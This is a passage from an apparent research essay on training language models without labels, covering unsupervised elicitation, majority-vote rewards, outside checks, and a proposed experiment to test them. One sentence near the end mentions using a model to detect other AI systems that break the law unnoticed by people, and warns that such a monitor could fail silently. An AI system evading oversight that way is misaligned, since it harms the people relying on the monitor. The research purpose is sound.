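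*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) apply weak-to-strong generalization to on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from feedback on responses it generated itself. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as eliciting latent knowledge, which fits the view that training mostly helps a model use abilities it already has.

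*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains models without a supervisor. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspect that such results depend on convenient test sets. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to label statements as true or false. Some of the methods had no labels. Others used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Three changes to the data caused trouble:

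- **A more conspicuous feature than truth.** When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth.
- **Few examples of one kind.** With 99% or 100% harmless examples in the training data, most methods were poor at detecting malicious computer commands. The probe trained on easy statements did well with the 70-billion-parameter model, ranking a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, but only 67% of the time with the smaller model.
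- **Questions without an answer.** The methods gave political value judgements scores almost as confident as those for mathematical solutions.

Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, so their results measure the quality of the labels but not what a model would learn from them. The results still weaken the hopeful argument, because when labels track a conspicuous feature instead of truth across a dataset, they share errors that a large batch doesn't average out.

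### What a vote cannot know

The opposing argument is that a label-free algorithm has no information beyond the model and the questions. Suppose two worlds have the same model and questions but different correct answers to some of those questions. Training would run identically in both worlds, so it could not produce the correct answers to those questions in both.

For mathematics, no such pair of worlds exists, because the answer follows from the question. A model that knows the rules could in principle work out answers it now gets wrong, which makes the repairs seen on MATH-500 possible. The boiling point of a newly made compound does not follow from the question, and neither does a particular reader's taste. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests such a taste with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun. Without labels, Llama 70B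 did no better than chance at picking it. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence for subjects in which answers depend on facts the model has never seen.

Even in mathematics, the model has to get the relevant rules mostly right for voting to work. If it has learned a false formula, it will make the same mistake on every question that needs that formula, and the shared parameters that transfer a skill between questions will transfer the mistake too. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that voting will fail under such widespread misconceptions. The extreme form of a shared error is giving the same answer to every question, and the 20-step runs were too short to show whether this would have developed.

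Hwang and Hwang show that exploration that treats all answers alike gives the model no information about which one to prefer, so keeping answers diverse does not resolve this objection.

### What an outside check changes

A check distinguishes the two imagined worlds because its verdict depends on which answer is true. For outvoted answers, a reliable check, such as the formal proofs that Chen and colleagues use, is enough.

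A check makes a long search worthwhile, although it can't supply answers the model never produces. If one response in 1,000 is correct, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. A program can pick it out for the model to learn from, whereas a vote would discard it. Programs can also check some answers that no person could judge unaided, such as a proof too long for anyone to read.

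Unlabelled text is another outside source of information in He and colleagues' survey. RPT rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a text, and DuPO rewards an output from which the model can reconstruct the original input. Such rewards can bring in facts that the model lacks. But text records what its writers believed, so it can correct errors that only the model makes more easily than errors its writers also made.

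No such check exists for conceptual research questions or for many value judgements. Canavan and colleagues also give the example of using a model to detect other AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. With no true labels from the task itself, a method could fail there unnoticed until it did serious harm.

### An experiment that would decide the question

He and colleagues studied open models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics with known answers, as did *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Larger models may transfer skills between questions more readily, but they may also be more confident in their errors. A decisive experiment would need several model families and sizes, and questions written after the models' training data was collected. The answers should be hard to guess, and training should use them only where stated.

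1. Sample 1,024 responses to each question from the untrained model, and sort the questions into those with a right majority, an outvoted correct answer and a missing one. If no response is correct, the chance of a correct response is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.
2. Set aside at least 400 questions of each kind for testing. A repair rate of 20% would then have a standard error of 2 percentage points.
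3. Train copies of the model in the four ways shown below, with several random seeds, and continue well past the point where plain voting usually collapses.
4. Measure majority accuracy on the outvoted test questions and pass@1,024 on the missing ones, and check the working behind each newly correct answer.

| Training | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Random rewards | The gain that needs no information about answers |
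| Votes, only on questions with a right majority | Transfer from questions the model judges well |
| Votes, on all questions | The additional effect of wrong votes |
| True answers, on all questions | The gain available from a perfect reward |

The second run needs true answers to select its questions, so it can serve as a diagnostic test but not as a label-free training method. If it repaired many more outvoted answers than random rewards did, the hopeful argument would hold for those answers. If it also produced more correct solutions to the missing questions than random rewards did, training would have created something very close to new ability. If only rewards based on true answers did either, the opposing argument would hold for the cases that matter.

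To test the effect of shared errors, the experimenters could fine-tune a copy of each model on text that teaches a false formula, then repeat the four runs. If the opposing argument is correct, voting should make the models rely on the formula more. But voting might make them rely on it less where it contradicts other things they know. Varying the number of these contradictions would show how much consistency can correct the error.

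To study answers that people can't check, researchers need a substitute task that people judge badly but whose correct answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one, in which the model must decide which of two blog posts a man wrote. Pretrained models are far better at this than people. Researchers could train a model on votes among its own answers, have people evaluate the results as they would in real use, and only then compare the results with the recorded answers. This would test both whether the model improved and whether people could tell.
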